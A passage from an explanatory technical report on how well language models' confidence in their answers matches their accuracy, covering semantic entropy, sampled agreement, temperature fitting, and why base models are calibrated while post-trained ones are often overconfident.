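| All three Canberra wordings split | 0.35, 0.32, 0.18, 0.15 | Sydney | 0.35 |
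| Both cities merged | 1.00 | either city | 1.00 |

In the earlier set of 100 such questions, the first answer is right on 65. If the grouping splits off one wording of that answer, the model looks underconfident, with confidence 0.50 and accuracy 65%. If it splits all three wordings apart, confidence is 0.35 and accuracy is 35%, which is perfect calibration, but the plurality answer is now the worse of the two. A good ECE therefore does not prove that the grouping is good.

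Merging the two cities into one class raises confidence to 1. If the same faulty rule is applied to the reference answer, the plurality answer always matches and the error goes undetected. A person who checks one randomly chosen answer from the merged class will find it correct only 54.5% of the time.

Lamb and colleagues checked their grouping on 100 questions with ten answers each, using a language model as a judge and then reviewing its judgments by hand. The grouping was right 94% of the time. Most errors separated replies that expressed the same lack of knowledge in different words, such as long refusals. These splits make the model's confidence too low on questions it can't answer.

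### Context and level of detail

Whether two answers mean the same thing can depend on the question, as with "7" and "7 am" in the ferry example, where a sensible grouping rule broke calibration.

Answers are harder to group when they differ in level of detail. Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 Chat when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. Two-way entailment put these in separate classes, so the method flagged the model's answers as made up, although they agreed with each other and with the reference.

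It might seem better to put all compatible answers in the same class, but compatibility does not produce classes. "1998" is compatible with both "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998", which contradict each other. Suppose these three answers have shares of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. At least three confidences are defensible:

- The model gives the year as 1998 with confidence 1.00.
- Two-way entailment makes "1998" the top class, with confidence 0.40.
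- Among the answers that name a day, 1 October has a share of 0.35 / 0.60, or 0.58.

The tester has to decide which level of detail matters and apply it to every answer. The easiest way is to ask for it in the prompt ("Give only the year"). Lamb and colleagues handle this in scoring by accepting any date in the right year if the reference gives only a year. This is sensible, but the answers have to be grouped at the same level of detail, so that the confidence predicts the event being scored. If the scorer accepts any date in 1998 while the grouping separates days, the model will look underconfident.

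### Graded similarity

With hard classes, two answers such as "1998" and "1 October 1998" must count as either the same or different. A graded method can count them as partly the same. Software converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, scaled to length 1. The similarity s of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 for identical meanings and 0 for unrelated ones.

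Multiplying each embedding v by its own transpose gives a matrix, v·vᵀ, and the average of these matrices over all samples is called a density matrix. Its eigenvalues (the amounts by which it stretches space along its main directions) are never negative and add up to 1, much like class probabilities. If the samples contain only two distinct embeddings, with shares p and q, the larger eigenvalue is

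λ = ½ · (1 + √(1 − 4pq(1 − s²)))

If two answers have shares of 0.65 and 0.35, λ is 0.65 when they are unrelated, 0.91 when their similarity is 0.8, and 1 when they are identical. As similarity increases, λ rises smoothly from the confidence for two separate classes to the confidence for one.

In *Eigenvalue Calibration for Semantic Embeddings of Large Language Models*, Gruber, Walha and colleagues (2026) treat a language model combined with embeddings as a predictor of density matrices. They argue that the usual calibration results for class probabilities do not carry over directly to eigenvalues, so they derive new results. They also correct the eigenvalues with a fitted temperature. In their experiments, current models were systematically overconfident.

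An eigenvalue of 0.91 describes how concentrated the meanings are, not a 91% chance that an answer is right. Estimating that chance still requires defining correctness and checking answers against it. Embeddings can also be similar when answers don't mean the same thing. "Canberra" and "Sydney" are both Australian cities, and if their embeddings had a similarity of 0.8, the method would give 0.91 for two answers that contradict each other.

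### Semantic entropy

Much of the research on sampled answers does not use the top share. It uses semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced to measure how widely the model's answers spread over different meanings:

SE = −Σ P(class k) · ln P(class k), over all classes k

Semantic entropy is 0 if every sample has the same meaning. In one of their examples, a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the answers are "Paris", "Rome" and "London", the semantic entropy is 0.94, the same as the ordinary entropy over strings. If the second answer is instead "It's Paris", the first two form one class with probability 0.9, and the semantic entropy falls to 0.33.

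Kuhn and colleagues tested the OPT family of base models, sampling ten answers per question. For the largest model, which has 30 billion parameters, semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Counting the distinct classes did nearly as well on TriviaQA (0.79) but not on CoQA (0.66). On TriviaQA, the model gave an average of 3.9 distinct answers to questions it got wrong and 1.9 to those it got right.

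Farquhar and colleagues extended the test to chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy and 0.698 for P(True). A version that uses only the number of samples in each class worked about as well, so the ranking does not depend on log-probabilities.

These results are about ranking. Semantic entropy is not a probability, and with ten samples it ranges from 0 to ln 10, or about 2.30. Rescaling it to run from 0 to 1 would not make it a forecast, because it can rank questions differently from the top share, the fraction of samples in the largest group. Ten samples that split 7 to 3 have an entropy of 0.61, while ten that split 8 to 1 to 1 have an entropy of 0.64, so the question with the larger top share has the higher entropy. The usual way to turn entropy into a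 forecast is to fit a mapping from entropy to the probability of being correct on questions with known answers, as with string scores.

Kuhn and colleagues chose AUROC over calibration measures because, they argued, calibration would require the total probability of every way to express the right answer, which is impossible to compute for free text. This is a problem when adding up string probabilities, but the share of sampled answers with the right meaning estimates the same total. Later researchers, including Nakkiran and colleagues and Lamb and colleagues, measured calibration this way.

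The settings that give the best ranking may also give poor calibration. Kuhn and colleagues found the highest AUROC on TriviaQA at a sampling temperature of 0.5. As the Canberra example showed, lowering the temperature raises the top answer's share of the samples without making that answer more likely to be right.

Both semantic entropy and the top share also miss errors that the model makes consistently. If a model has learned a misconception and repeats it in every sample, its entropy is 0 and its top share is 1. Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to detect confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. For example, a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes another one. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024)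 classes semantic entropy as aleatoric uncertainty, the spread in one model's outputs. It distinguishes this from epistemic uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the model has learned the right thing.

### The bias from small samples

On average, the share of samples that fall in any fixed class equals the model's probability for that class. But semantic confidence is the share of the largest class in the sample, which is too high on average. For example, suppose a model gives two answers with different meanings probability 0.5 each, and the tester draws ten samples. The larger class will contain about 62% of the samples on average.

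| Split of the ten samples | Probability | Top share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 5 | 0.246 | 0.5 |
| 6 to 4 | 0.410 | 0.6 |
| 7 to 3 | 0.234 | 0.7 |
| 8 to 2 | 0.088 | 0.8 |
| 9 to 1 | 0.020 | 0.9 |
| 10 to 0 | 0.002 | 1.0 |

When two answers are equally likely, the top share can't be less than 0.5, so random variation can only push it up. It averages 0.62 with ten samples and 0.56 with 50. A calibrated model's most common answer is right half the time on these questions, so with ten samples the model looks overconfident by 0.12. The bias grows with the number of plausible answers. With five answers at 0.2 each, the top share of ten samples averages 0.38, nearly twice the true probability.

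Small samples also make the plurality answer less accurate. On the Canberra questions, the less likely answer becomes the plurality answer in about 17% of ten-sample draws. This lowers the plurality answer's accuracy from 65% to 60%, while the top share averages 68%. With 50 samples, both figures are within half a percentage point of 65%.

The tester can remove this bias by choosing the plurality answer from one batch of samples and using that answer's share of a second batch as the confidence. For the two answers at 0.5, the second share averages 0.5. That share is still noisy, and a few questions will get 0.8 by chance, so the highest-confidence bins can still look overconfident. More samples reduce this noise. The number of samples is part of the definition of the confidence, so a correction fitted with ten samples may be wrong for fifty.

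### Seven ways to score the same samples

Lamb and colleagues compared seven formulas for semantic confidence. All of them start from the same classes of sampled answers, score each class, and divide each score by the sum of the scores. Most use each sample's length-normalized string score, r. For example, seven of ten samples might fall in class A, each with r = 0.8, and the other three in class B, each with r = 0.6.

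| Measure | Score of a class | Confidence in A |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | number of samples | 0.70 |
| Likelihood-based | sum of r | 0.76 |
| Mean likelihood | average of r | 0.57 |
| Internal consistency | sum of r, times e^(−H), where H is the entropy of the r values within the class | 0.57 |
| Bayesian | share of samples, times the product of all r | 0.69 |
| Tempered Bayesian | the Bayesian score to the power 1/α (here α = 0.5) | 0.84 |
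| Gibbs | share of samples, times the product of all r to the power α (here α = 0.5) | 0.70 |

The confidence for the same ten samples ranges from 0.57 to 0.84. Only the empirical measure directly estimates the probability of a class as defined at the start of this section. This measure is the same as the semantic confidence of Nakkiran and colleagues.

The other formulas can give odd results. The mean likelihood ignores how many samples a class has, so a class with nine samples and a class with one get 0.5 each if their values of r are equal. The Bayesian score multiplies one factor below 1 for every sample, which penalizes large classes. If r is 0.7 for all ten samples, class A gets a confidence of 0.36 and the minority answer gets the higher confidence. This may be why Lamb and colleagues found lower accuracy on one dataset when they used the Bayesian or Gibbs measure to choose the answer.

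### Fitting a temperature

Lamb and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether correcting token probabilities also corrects confidence in meanings. They tested three instruction-tuned models: Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and Ministral 8B Instruct (called Mistral in the results). The questions came from TriviaQA, Natural Questions (real queries to Google) and SQuAD, which supplies a passage containing the answer. The researchers sampled ten answers per question from each model, using 2,000 test questions from each dataset, and repeated the whole process four times.

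They compared temperatures of 0.5 and 1.0, both used in earlier research, with a temperature fitted for each model and dataset. They fitted it by reducing the loss on the tokens of reference answers to about 60,000 other questions. They used two versions of the loss and chose among the fitted settings by Brier score on another 2,000 questions. The fitted temperature applies to every token the model samples, so it changes which answers appear as well as their scores.

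The paper's "Base" label is confusing because it refers to instruction-tuned models without a fitted correction. None of the results are for base models in the usual sense, whose calibration the next section covers.

The table gives the calibration error of the empirical measure. The paper uses adaptive calibration error, which is like ECE but puts the same number of cases in each bin.

| Dataset | Model | Labelled "Base" (1.0) | Labelled "SE" (0.5) | Fitted | Fitted temperature |
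|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama | 0.184 | 0.070 | 0.049 | 1.26 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen | 0.308 | 0.165 | 0.080 | 1.80 |
| TriviaQA | Mistral | 0.175 | 0.062 | 0.064 | 1.18 |
| Natural Questions | Llama | 0.356 | 0.158 | 0.057 | 2.00 |
| Natural Questions | Qwen | 0.487 | 0.319 | 0.155 | 2.41 |
| Natural Questions | Mistral | 0.300 | 0.087 | 0.055 | 1.70 |
| SQuAD | Llama | 0.047 | 0.042 | 0.049 | 1.38 |
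| SQuAD | Qwen | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 1.75 |
| SQuAD | Mistral | 0.060 | 0.081 | 0.104 | 1.09 |

The labels for the two fixed temperatures, 0.5 and 1.0, are probably swapped. Lower temperatures make samples agree more, which raises confidence. Every fitted temperature here is above 1, so the models were already overconfident at 1.0 and should be worse at 0.5. But on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the column labelled 0.5 is much better than the one labelled 1.0. For Mistral on TriviaQA, the fitted temperature was exactly 1.00 for five of the other measures, so the fitted results should match those at 1.0. On four of the five, they match the column labelled 0.5 to within 0.001.

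If the labels are swapped, sampling at 0.5 produced the largest errors on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and ordinary sampling at 1.0 produced the errors in the second column. The fitted temperature would then have reduced error relative to ordinary sampling in five of these six cases, by about half or more in three. The paper's conclusion that fitting beats both fixed temperatures doesn't depend on the labels, but the size of the gain over ordinary sampling does.

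Fitting a temperature did not improve calibration on SQuAD. The models were right on about 95% of those questions, so their high confidence was mostly justified, and raising the temperature made their confidence too low. For Llama, fitting also raised the Brier score of the empirical measure from 0.051 in the "Base" row to 0.067. Anyone who fits a temperature should therefore keep the uncorrected model as a candidate.

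The fitted temperature improved ranking on SQuAD. Relative to the column labelled 0.5, AUROC for the empirical measure rose from 0.74 to 0.80 for Llama and from 0.62 to 0.73 for Qwen. A likely reason is that at low temperatures all ten samples agree on most questions, so most answers tie at confidence 1. A higher temperature breaks the ties, and answers that the samples still agree on are more likely to be right. The gains were smaller elsewhere, and for Mistral on Natural Questions AUROC fell from 0.748 to 0.728.

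Two corrections more flexible than a single temperature did worse overall. One was a version of Platt scaling with two numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The other, adaptive temperature scaling, trains a small network to choose a separate temperature at each position. This network often reached almost zero training loss but still gave poor semantic confidence. Lamb and colleagues suggest that it learned to fit filler tokens, which a single temperature can't adapt to separately. The evidence for this explanation is indirect.

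They also changed how semantic entropy is evaluated. Kuhn and colleagues measured entropy on samples but scored an answer generated separately. They instead scored an answer from the highest-confidence class, which generally gave a better ranking of correct answers above incorrect ones. With the fitted temperature and the empirical measure, Qwen's AUROC on SQuAD was 0.780 this way and 0.707 with a separate greedy answer.

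Lamb and colleagues score the top class generously, drawing up to four answers from it and counting the class as right if any of them matches the reference. This avoids penalizing unusual wording, but it can hide cases where answers with different meanings were merged. If a class wrongly combined six right answers and four wrong ones, one answer drawn at random would be right 60% of the time, but at least one of four would be right more than 99% of the time.

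Finally, they varied the number of samples from 5 to 25 for Llama on Natural Questions. Ranking barely changed, while calibration improved up to about ten samples and then levelled off. The bias in the top share would produce this kind of improvement. Ten samples were enough for this model and dataset, but the two-answer example shows that ten can be too few when the model is evenly split between answers.

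### Long answers with many claims

Grouping whole answers stops working when they contain many claims. Ten sampled biographies of the same person will include different facts, so no two will mean exactly the same thing. Each one forms its own class, and the top share is 0.1 whether the biographies are accurate or made up.

Sampling each sentence again doesn't solve the problem, as Farquhar and colleagues explain, because one sample may describe the person's family and the next their profession. The model is then uncertain about what to mention, which says little about whether it knows the facts. They instead used a method that works on single claims:

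1. Split the biography into factual claims.
2. Have a language model write questions to which each claim could be the answer.
3. Have the original model answer each question three times, without reusing its biography.
4. Group these answers together with the original claim and compute the semantic entropy.
5. Average the entropy over all the questions for the claim.

They applied it to biographies of 21 people that GPT-4 had written, and labelled 150 claims as true or false by hand. The method was better at ranking false claims above true ones than either asking GPT-4 whether a claim was likely to be true or using a version of P(True) adapted to paragraphs. The test is small, and the scores are coarse because, with four answers per question, the entropy can take only five values, from 0 when all four agree to 1.39 when they all differ.

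This gives each claim a score, which is useful for highlighting doubtful passages. If a tester calibrates the scores, the average score predicts the fraction of claims that are true. It does not predict whether the whole biography is free of errors, for the same reason that calibrated tokens do not guarantee calibrated strings.

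## When sampled confidence is calibrated without correction

On trivia and search questions, the tuned models that Lamb and colleagues tested needed a fitted temperature before the share of samples giving the most common answer came close to their accuracy. Base models often need no correction. Nakkiran and colleagues found that when a base model answers a question directly, its semantic confidence usually matches how often its most common answer is right. This needs explaining because developers train base models only to predict tokens, and a model can be calibrated on tokens without being calibrated on answers. Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation that starts from the training loss.

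The property they want to explain is calibration relative to a collapsing function B. Let k* be the model's most likely class under B, and c its semantic confidence. The model is calibrated for B on a set of questions if

P(the reference is in class k* | the model gives k* probability c) = c, for every c

The theory also has to explain which choices of B work.

### Miscalibration as avoidable loss

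If a model's plurality answer is right on only 60% of the questions where its semantic confidence is 0.7, the model could lower its loss by moving some probability out of that answer's class. Multiplying the probability of every string in the class by 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.857, and of every other string by 0.4 / 0.3 = 1.333, lowers the class's probability from 0.7 to 0.6.

The loss rises by 0.154 on the 60% of questions where the reference is in the top class and falls by 0.288 on the other 40%. The average change is

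0.6 × 0.154 − 0.4 × 0.288 = −0.023

The probabilities of all the strings in a class change by the same factor, so the reduction in loss doesn't depend on how many wordings the answer has. A model can be very unsure how the reference will phrase an answer and still have a higher loss because it is overconfident about the answer's meaning.

The saving falls quickly as the error shrinks. If the plurality answer were right 68% of the time instead of 60%, the correction would save only 0.0009. Nakkiran and colleagues prove a bound which implies that, if the calibration error is e, some adjustment of this kind can save at least 2e². Training therefore pushes strongly against large errors but only weakly against small ones.

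### The equivalence theorem

The correction above belongs to a family of adjustments, each defined by a function τ that assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each level of confidence. On each question, the adjustment multiplies the probability of every string in the top class by e^τ(c), where c is the model's semantic confidence, and rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. Setting τ(0.7) to −0.44 lowers a confidence of 0.7 to 0.6.

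A model is locally loss-optimal for this family if no choice of τ lowers its average loss. According to the theorem, a model is calibrated for B exactly when it is locally loss-optimal for the adjustments that B defines. The proof has three steps:

1. Apply the adjustment at a small strength ε, replacing τ with ε·τ. As ε increases from 0, the average loss changes at a rate equal to the average of τ(c) · (c − r), where r is 1 if the reference is in the top class and 0 if not.
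2. If the model is calibrated, r averages c among questions with confidence c, so the rate is 0 for every τ. The loss is a convex function of ε, so a curve that is flat at 0 has its minimum there, and no adjustment helps.
3. If the model is overconfident at some level c, choose a τ that is negative there and 0 elsewhere. The rate is then negative, so a small adjustment lowers the loss. For underconfidence, choose a positive τ.

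The theorem holds for any model, any B and any set of questions. It doesn't imply that a real model is calibrated, because its loss might still be reducible after training.

### Making the correction token by token

The adjustment applies to whole strings, but a language model produces one token at a time, so it would have to spread the correction over its next-token probabilities. Nakkiran and colleagues derive how:

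new probability of token t ∝ old probability of t × [1 + (e^τ(c) − 1) · g(t)]

Here g(t) is the chance that the answer will end up in the top class if the model writes t next. In the Canberra question, the semantic confidence is 0.65. If the model's plurality answers at this confidence are right only 55% of the time, the correction factor e^τ(c) is 0.658.

| First token | Old probability | g | New probability |
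|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.32 | 1 | 0.27 |
| It's | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| The | 0.15 | 1 | 0.13 |
| Sydney | 0.25 | 0 | 0.32 |

The probability of "It's" hardly changes because either city can follow it. For answers that begin with "It's", the correction comes one token later, when the probability of "Canberra" drops from 0.64 to 0.54. Canberra's total probability over all the wordings falls to 0.55.

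To make this correction, the network needs c and the values of g at the first token, before any answer exists. For that it must predict, from the question, how often its own answers would name each city, but it doesn't need the right answer. Nakkiran and colleagues call this the model "knowing" its distribution over answers. This is plausible for a question about a capital city, but much less so for a problem whose answer depends on pages of working.

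The need for c and g also limits what a next-token test can show. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues lowered the loss of public base models by less than 0.34% with corrections that used only the next-token probabilities, not the text before them. They point out that the loss a correction removes is a lower bound on the calibration error, so a small gain doesn't prove that little error remains. Such a correction also can't identify which tokens lead to Canberra, so it would miss most errors in semantic confidence.

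### What is proved and what is conjectured

The full explanation needs three steps, and only the first has a complete proof.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| A model is calibrated for its top class exactly when no adjustment in the family lowers its loss | Proved |
| Pretraining leaves no saving that the model could easily learn to make | Assumed, with a proof of a weaker result |
| The adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict the classes of its own answers from the question | Partly proved: a small circuit can compute the adjustment from c and g, but there is no proof that training would find it |

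The second step is based on a weaker result, a 2024 theorem by Błasiok and colleagues. If small networks can represent a set of adjustments, then minimizing the loss over slightly larger networks gives a model that those adjustments can't improve. Assuming this carries over to large language models goes beyond the theorem.

The way developers train language models makes it more plausible that base models are calibrated without correction. Developers watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises. People who train image classifiers care about accuracy, so they often continue after the held-out loss has begun to rise. This may be why the ResNet of Guo and colleagues was so overconfident while base language models are not.

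In practice, Nakkiran and colleagues test a simpler condition. They expect a base model to be calibrated for B if it can easily learn to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of its own answers over B's classes. They ignore the values of g later in the answer because they reason that the prediction is hardest at the start. Their condition also requires predicting the whole distribution, although the theorem needs only the probability of the top class.

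However, the conclusion covers only the top class. The equivalence theorem also has a version for full calibration, where every class's probability has to be right, but the second step then becomes implausible because there are too many adjustments to learn. If we round probabilities to the nearest tenth, adjusting the top class takes about ten numbers, one for each confidence level. With ten classes, there are 92,378 possible rounded distributions, and each might need its own correction for every class.

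A single sampled answer may belong to the second most common class. If that class has a share of 0.35, the theory does not imply that the answer will be right 35% of the time.

### A weaker kind of calibration

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use a similar argument to reach a much weaker conclusion. They treat a base model as a distribution over complete texts. Their measure, δ, covers every text to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, where E is the set of plausible texts that contain an error. It is the difference between the total probability of those texts under the model and their total probability in the training distribution.

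Suppose the model gives the collection a probability of 0.60 and the collection's true share is 0.55, so δ is 0.05. If we multiply the probability of every text in the collection by s and rescale all probabilities to sum to 1, the loss increases with s at a rate of 0.60 − 0.55 = 0.05 at s = 1. A slightly smaller s would therefore lower the loss. If a model can represent this adjustment, training should make δ small.

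But δ is based on one total at one threshold, whereas ECE covers every level of confidence. δ also depends on the probability of exact texts, so if a common fact has hundreds of wordings, each could fall below the threshold. A model that gives every text the same probability has a δ of 0, since none of its texts is above the threshold. So a small δ is not evidence that answers with a semantic confidence of 0.7 are right 70% of the time.

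A small δ is enough for what Kalai and colleagues want to prove, which is that base models make mistakes even when their training text has none:

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V| / |E| − δ

V is the set of valid texts and E is the set of errors. The misclassification rate is how often texts are sorted wrongly when an even mix of valid texts and random errors is divided by whether the model's probability is above or below 1/|E|. For birthdays that never appear in the training text, this rate is close to one half, and there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. If δ is 0.05, the error rate is at least about 1 − 0.003 − 0.05, or 95%, where 1 is twice the misclassification rate and 0.003 is 1/364.

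A model like this can still be semantically calibrated. If it doesn't know when someone was born, its samples will scatter over many dates, and the most common date will have a low share. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. Each answer looks confident by itself, but the disagreement among them shows that the model was guessing.

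### Tests on base models

Nakkiran and colleagues tested their theory on four sets of open questions:

- **TriviaQA:** trivia.
- **SimpleQA:** short factual questions that its creators chose because they were hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.
- **GSM8K:** school mathematics problems.
- **OpenMathInstruct-2:** mostly competition mathematics, with about 16% of its problems derived from GSM8K.

They used up to 10,000 questions from each set, with five worked examples in the prompt, and drew 50 answers to each question at temperature 1. Depending on the prompt, the model answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or (for mathematics only) after writing out its reasoning. The examples for the sentence style varied in phrasing so that the model's answers would too. The results below are for the first two styles, because reasoning gives different results and has its own section.

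They report SmoothECE, a version of ECE that compares confidence with accuracy along a smooth curve instead of in bins. They fixed the smoothing width at 0.05, which makes it behave much like ECE with bins of that width. The score gives only a loose bound on miscalibration. With this setting, a score of 0.02 implies that the confidences are, on average, at most about 0.07 from a perfectly calibrated set.

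The paper reports more than 650 evaluations on "Qwen, Gemini, Mistral, and Llama-family models", but its model tables list Google's open-weight Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 and no Gemini models. "Gemini" is almost certainly a slip, and it would be wrong to cite the paper as evidence about Gemini. The tables have 28 base models and 35 tuned ones, including Microsoft's phi-4, and the charts show two more tuned Mistral models. Each of these 65 models has ten combinations of dataset and style, which gives about 650 evaluations.

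Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or in a sentence. Models with fewer than a billion parameters did about as well as those with 70 billion, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. On multiple-choice questions, by contrast, Kadavath and colleagues found that larger base models were better calibrated.

A low error is weaker evidence of good calibration on hard questions, though. If a model's 50 samples rarely agree and its most common answer is rarely right, confidence and accuracy are both close to 0, and so is the gap between them. The TriviaQA results are more convincing because the dataset has many questions that a model can answer and many that it can't.

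### What post-training changes

The theory applies to models trained with log loss, so it gives no reason to expect calibration after training that maximizes a reward. Suppose answer A is right on 60 of 100 similar questions and answer B on the other 40, and nothing in a question reveals which. If a model answers A with probability q and earns a point for each right answer, its average reward is

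0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

This is highest at q = 1, so a model trained for long enough would answer A every time, with a semantic confidence of 1 and an accuracy of 60%. Log loss would be lowest at q = 0.6. Kalai and colleagues similarly point out that when a benchmark gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model that always guesses scores higher than one that admits uncertainty.

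Nakkiran and colleagues found that many of their tuned models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. The charts for the Qwen3 family on competition mathematics show an extreme case.

| Parameters | Base, short answer | Base, sentence | Tuned, short answer | Tuned, sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.941 | 0.490 |
| 8 billion | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.947 | 0.507 |
| 14 billion | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.951 | 0.504 |

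An overconfident model can have an error of 0.95 only if nearly all its samples agree and nearly all its plurality answers are wrong. The test itself may have contributed to errors this large. Qwen models sometimes wrote out their reasoning when told to answer in a word, so the researchers discarded any response with more than 15 characters before its first line break. Qwen3's tuned models normally start their reasoning with a short marker. If that marker passed the filter, it would count as the same wrong answer every time. The paper doesn't address this possibility.

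A comparison within one family of models is better evidence. It covers the base model Mistral 7B and two versions that other developers built from it. One had only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model with log loss on example responses. The other had supervised fine-tuning followed by Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on paired responses. When the models answered in sentences, the DPO version was badly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

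This fits the theory, because log loss, unlike DPO's loss, favours true probabilities. Suppose a model is evenly split between two answers, and the people comparing them prefer the first 60% of the time. DPO's loss is lowest when the odds of the first answer have grown by a factor of (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β), where β controls how far training can move the model. At a common setting of β = 0.1, the factor is 58, which raises the first answer's probability from 50% to 98%. The model becomes nearly certain because of a mild preference that may not have been about correctness.

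Post-training doesn't always have this effect, which was seen in one family of 7-billion-parameter models. In the charts, Ministral 8B Instruct has errors of 0.020, 0.017 and 0.138 for its three styles on competition mathematics, so in at least one direct style it was as well calibrated as the base models. Müller and colleagues also found that agreement among repeated answers from tuned models was well calibrated, although their questions called for long scientific reasoning.

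In the November 2025 abstract, Nakkiran and colleagues blame "RL instruction-tuning" for breaking calibration. Their paper counts DPO as a form of reinforcement learning (RL). In the ICLR 2026 abstract, they changed the phrase to "instruction-tuning procedures". The earlier wording fits their comparison better, since supervised fine-tuning damaged calibration much less than DPO did.

Supervised fine-tuning can also cause miscalibration, however. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction Tuning* (2026) studied models tuned on examples in widely used languages. The tuning brought little or no gain in accuracy and left the models miscalibrated. Label smoothing, which trains a model to give the example token slightly less than full probability, kept them better calibrated in all the languages tested. This is consistent with the theory, which only covers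 questions like those in the training data, but it means that log loss alone doesn't guarantee calibration when people use a tuned model in other languages.

### Using the base model's calibration

Research from 2026 has used the contrast between base and tuned models more than it has retested the theory. *BaseCal* (2026) takes the confidence for a tuned model's response from the base model it came from. To avoid the extra compute of running a second model, the paper also trains a small component that estimates the base model's internal state from the tuned model's state at the same point. The base model's output layer then turns this estimate into probabilities. The method needs no labelled answers, and across five datasets and three model families it cut ECE by an average of 42.9% compared with the best other label-free methods. This supports the idea that post-training damages the base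 model's calibration, but it doesn't test sampled agreement, because the confidence comes from the base model's probabilities for the response.

*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) changes the reward used in reinforcement learning. The model samples several answers to each question, and the reward for each answer depends on whether it is correct and how well it agrees with the others. This is meant to reshape the distribution of answers so that their agreement better predicts correctness. Other methods train the model to state a confidence and leave that distribution mostly unchanged.

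### Predicting calibration without the answers

The theory leads to an unusual test, because it predicts calibration from the model and the questions alone. Nakkiran and colleagues ran it on base models from the Qwen2.5 family with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters:

1. Sample 50 answers to each GSM8K question and reduce each one to its final answer.
2. Add a small set of trainable weights to the model, known as a LoRA adapter, and train them to produce those final answers directly from the question.
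3. On 2,000 held-out questions, measure the adapted model's log loss on the original model's final answers.
4. Subtract the original model's semantic entropy. What remains is the gap between the adapter's predictions and the best possible ones.

In the Canberra example, the semantic entropy is 0.647. An adapter that predicted Canberra with probability 0.65 would have a loss of 0.647 and a gap of 0. One that predicted it with probability 0.9 would have a loss of 0.874 and a gap of 0.227. The adapter only has to predict what the original model would answer, not what the capital of Australia is.

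Five model sizes and three response styles gave 15 combinations. Those with small gaps had small calibration errors, as the theory predicts. Large gaps occurred when models used reasoning and when the smallest model answered in sentences. The pattern therefore depends on about six of the 15 points, all from one model family and one dataset. It separates easy cases from hard ones, but doesn't show how much a given gap will add to the calibration error.

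A small gap is also only a prediction. Someone with a few hundred labelled questions can measure calibration directly for much less than it costs to train an adapter, which took a machine with eight A100 GPUs in these experiments. The probe is more useful when labels are expensive, for example to decide which types of question to label first.

### Where the argument stops

Strictly, the theory predicts calibration only on questions drawn from the model's training distribution. Language models train on much more than trivia, so Nakkiran and colleagues assume that the training text is broad enough for the model to behave as if it had trained on each test set. The prompt must also resemble the training text. Theirs always included five worked examples, so results may differ for a question asked without them.

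Good calibration on several datasets at once also requires that the model can tell them apart. If it is overconfident on one type of question and underconfident on another, it can correct both only if the questions differ in some way it can detect. The four test sets are easy to distinguish. A mixture of reliable and unreliable medical questions, all worded alike, might not be, and the model could then remain overconfident on some and underconfident on others.

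The evidence is also narrow, since it comes from only four datasets, two of mathematics problems and two of short factual questions. It doesn't cover code, legal advice or translation, where even defining the classes is harder. All the base models have public weights and at most 72 billion parameters. The strongest commercial models are available only after post-training, and the theory doesn't predict that post-trained models will be calibrated.

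Popular misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking knuckles causes arthritis, are the clearest case where calibration should fail. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect different behaviour on TruthfulQA, whose questions fall outside the distribution their theory covers, but they did not test this.

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a tuned model, ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". It never gave the right answer, 1. It answered 2 or 3 every time, so its most common answer, though wrong, had a share of at least 0.5.

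## Asking the model whether its answer is correct

Sampling can miss errors like DeepSeek-V3's ten miscounts of the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", because a model that repeats a mistake gives consistent answers. A tester can instead show the model one answer and ask whether it is correct. The answer can come from any source, and the check can take one extra call to the model instead of ten or fifty.

### Three ways to ask

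Kadavath and colleagues obtain P(True) like this:

1. Sample an answer to the question.
2. Put the question and the proposed answer in a new prompt, and ask whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False.
3. Read the probabilities of the two labels as the next token, and normalize them.

If the model assigns a probability of 0.72 to (A) True and 0.18 to (B) False, P(True) is 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.80. A tester without access to log-probabilities can ask for the verdict 20 times and take the fraction that are "True". Sixteen "True" verdicts also give 0.80, with a standard error of about 0.09.

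P(IK) is an estimate, made before the model answers, of the probability that it will answer correctly. It can come from a trained predictor or from asking the model directly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses a prompt that instructs the model to say whether it knows the answer, and to return "Yes" only if it is sure. A single "Yes" is not a probability, and the prompt doesn't define how sure the model must be. The share of "Yes" replies over many tries is a number from 0 to 1, but it still needs to be checked against how often the model answers correctly.

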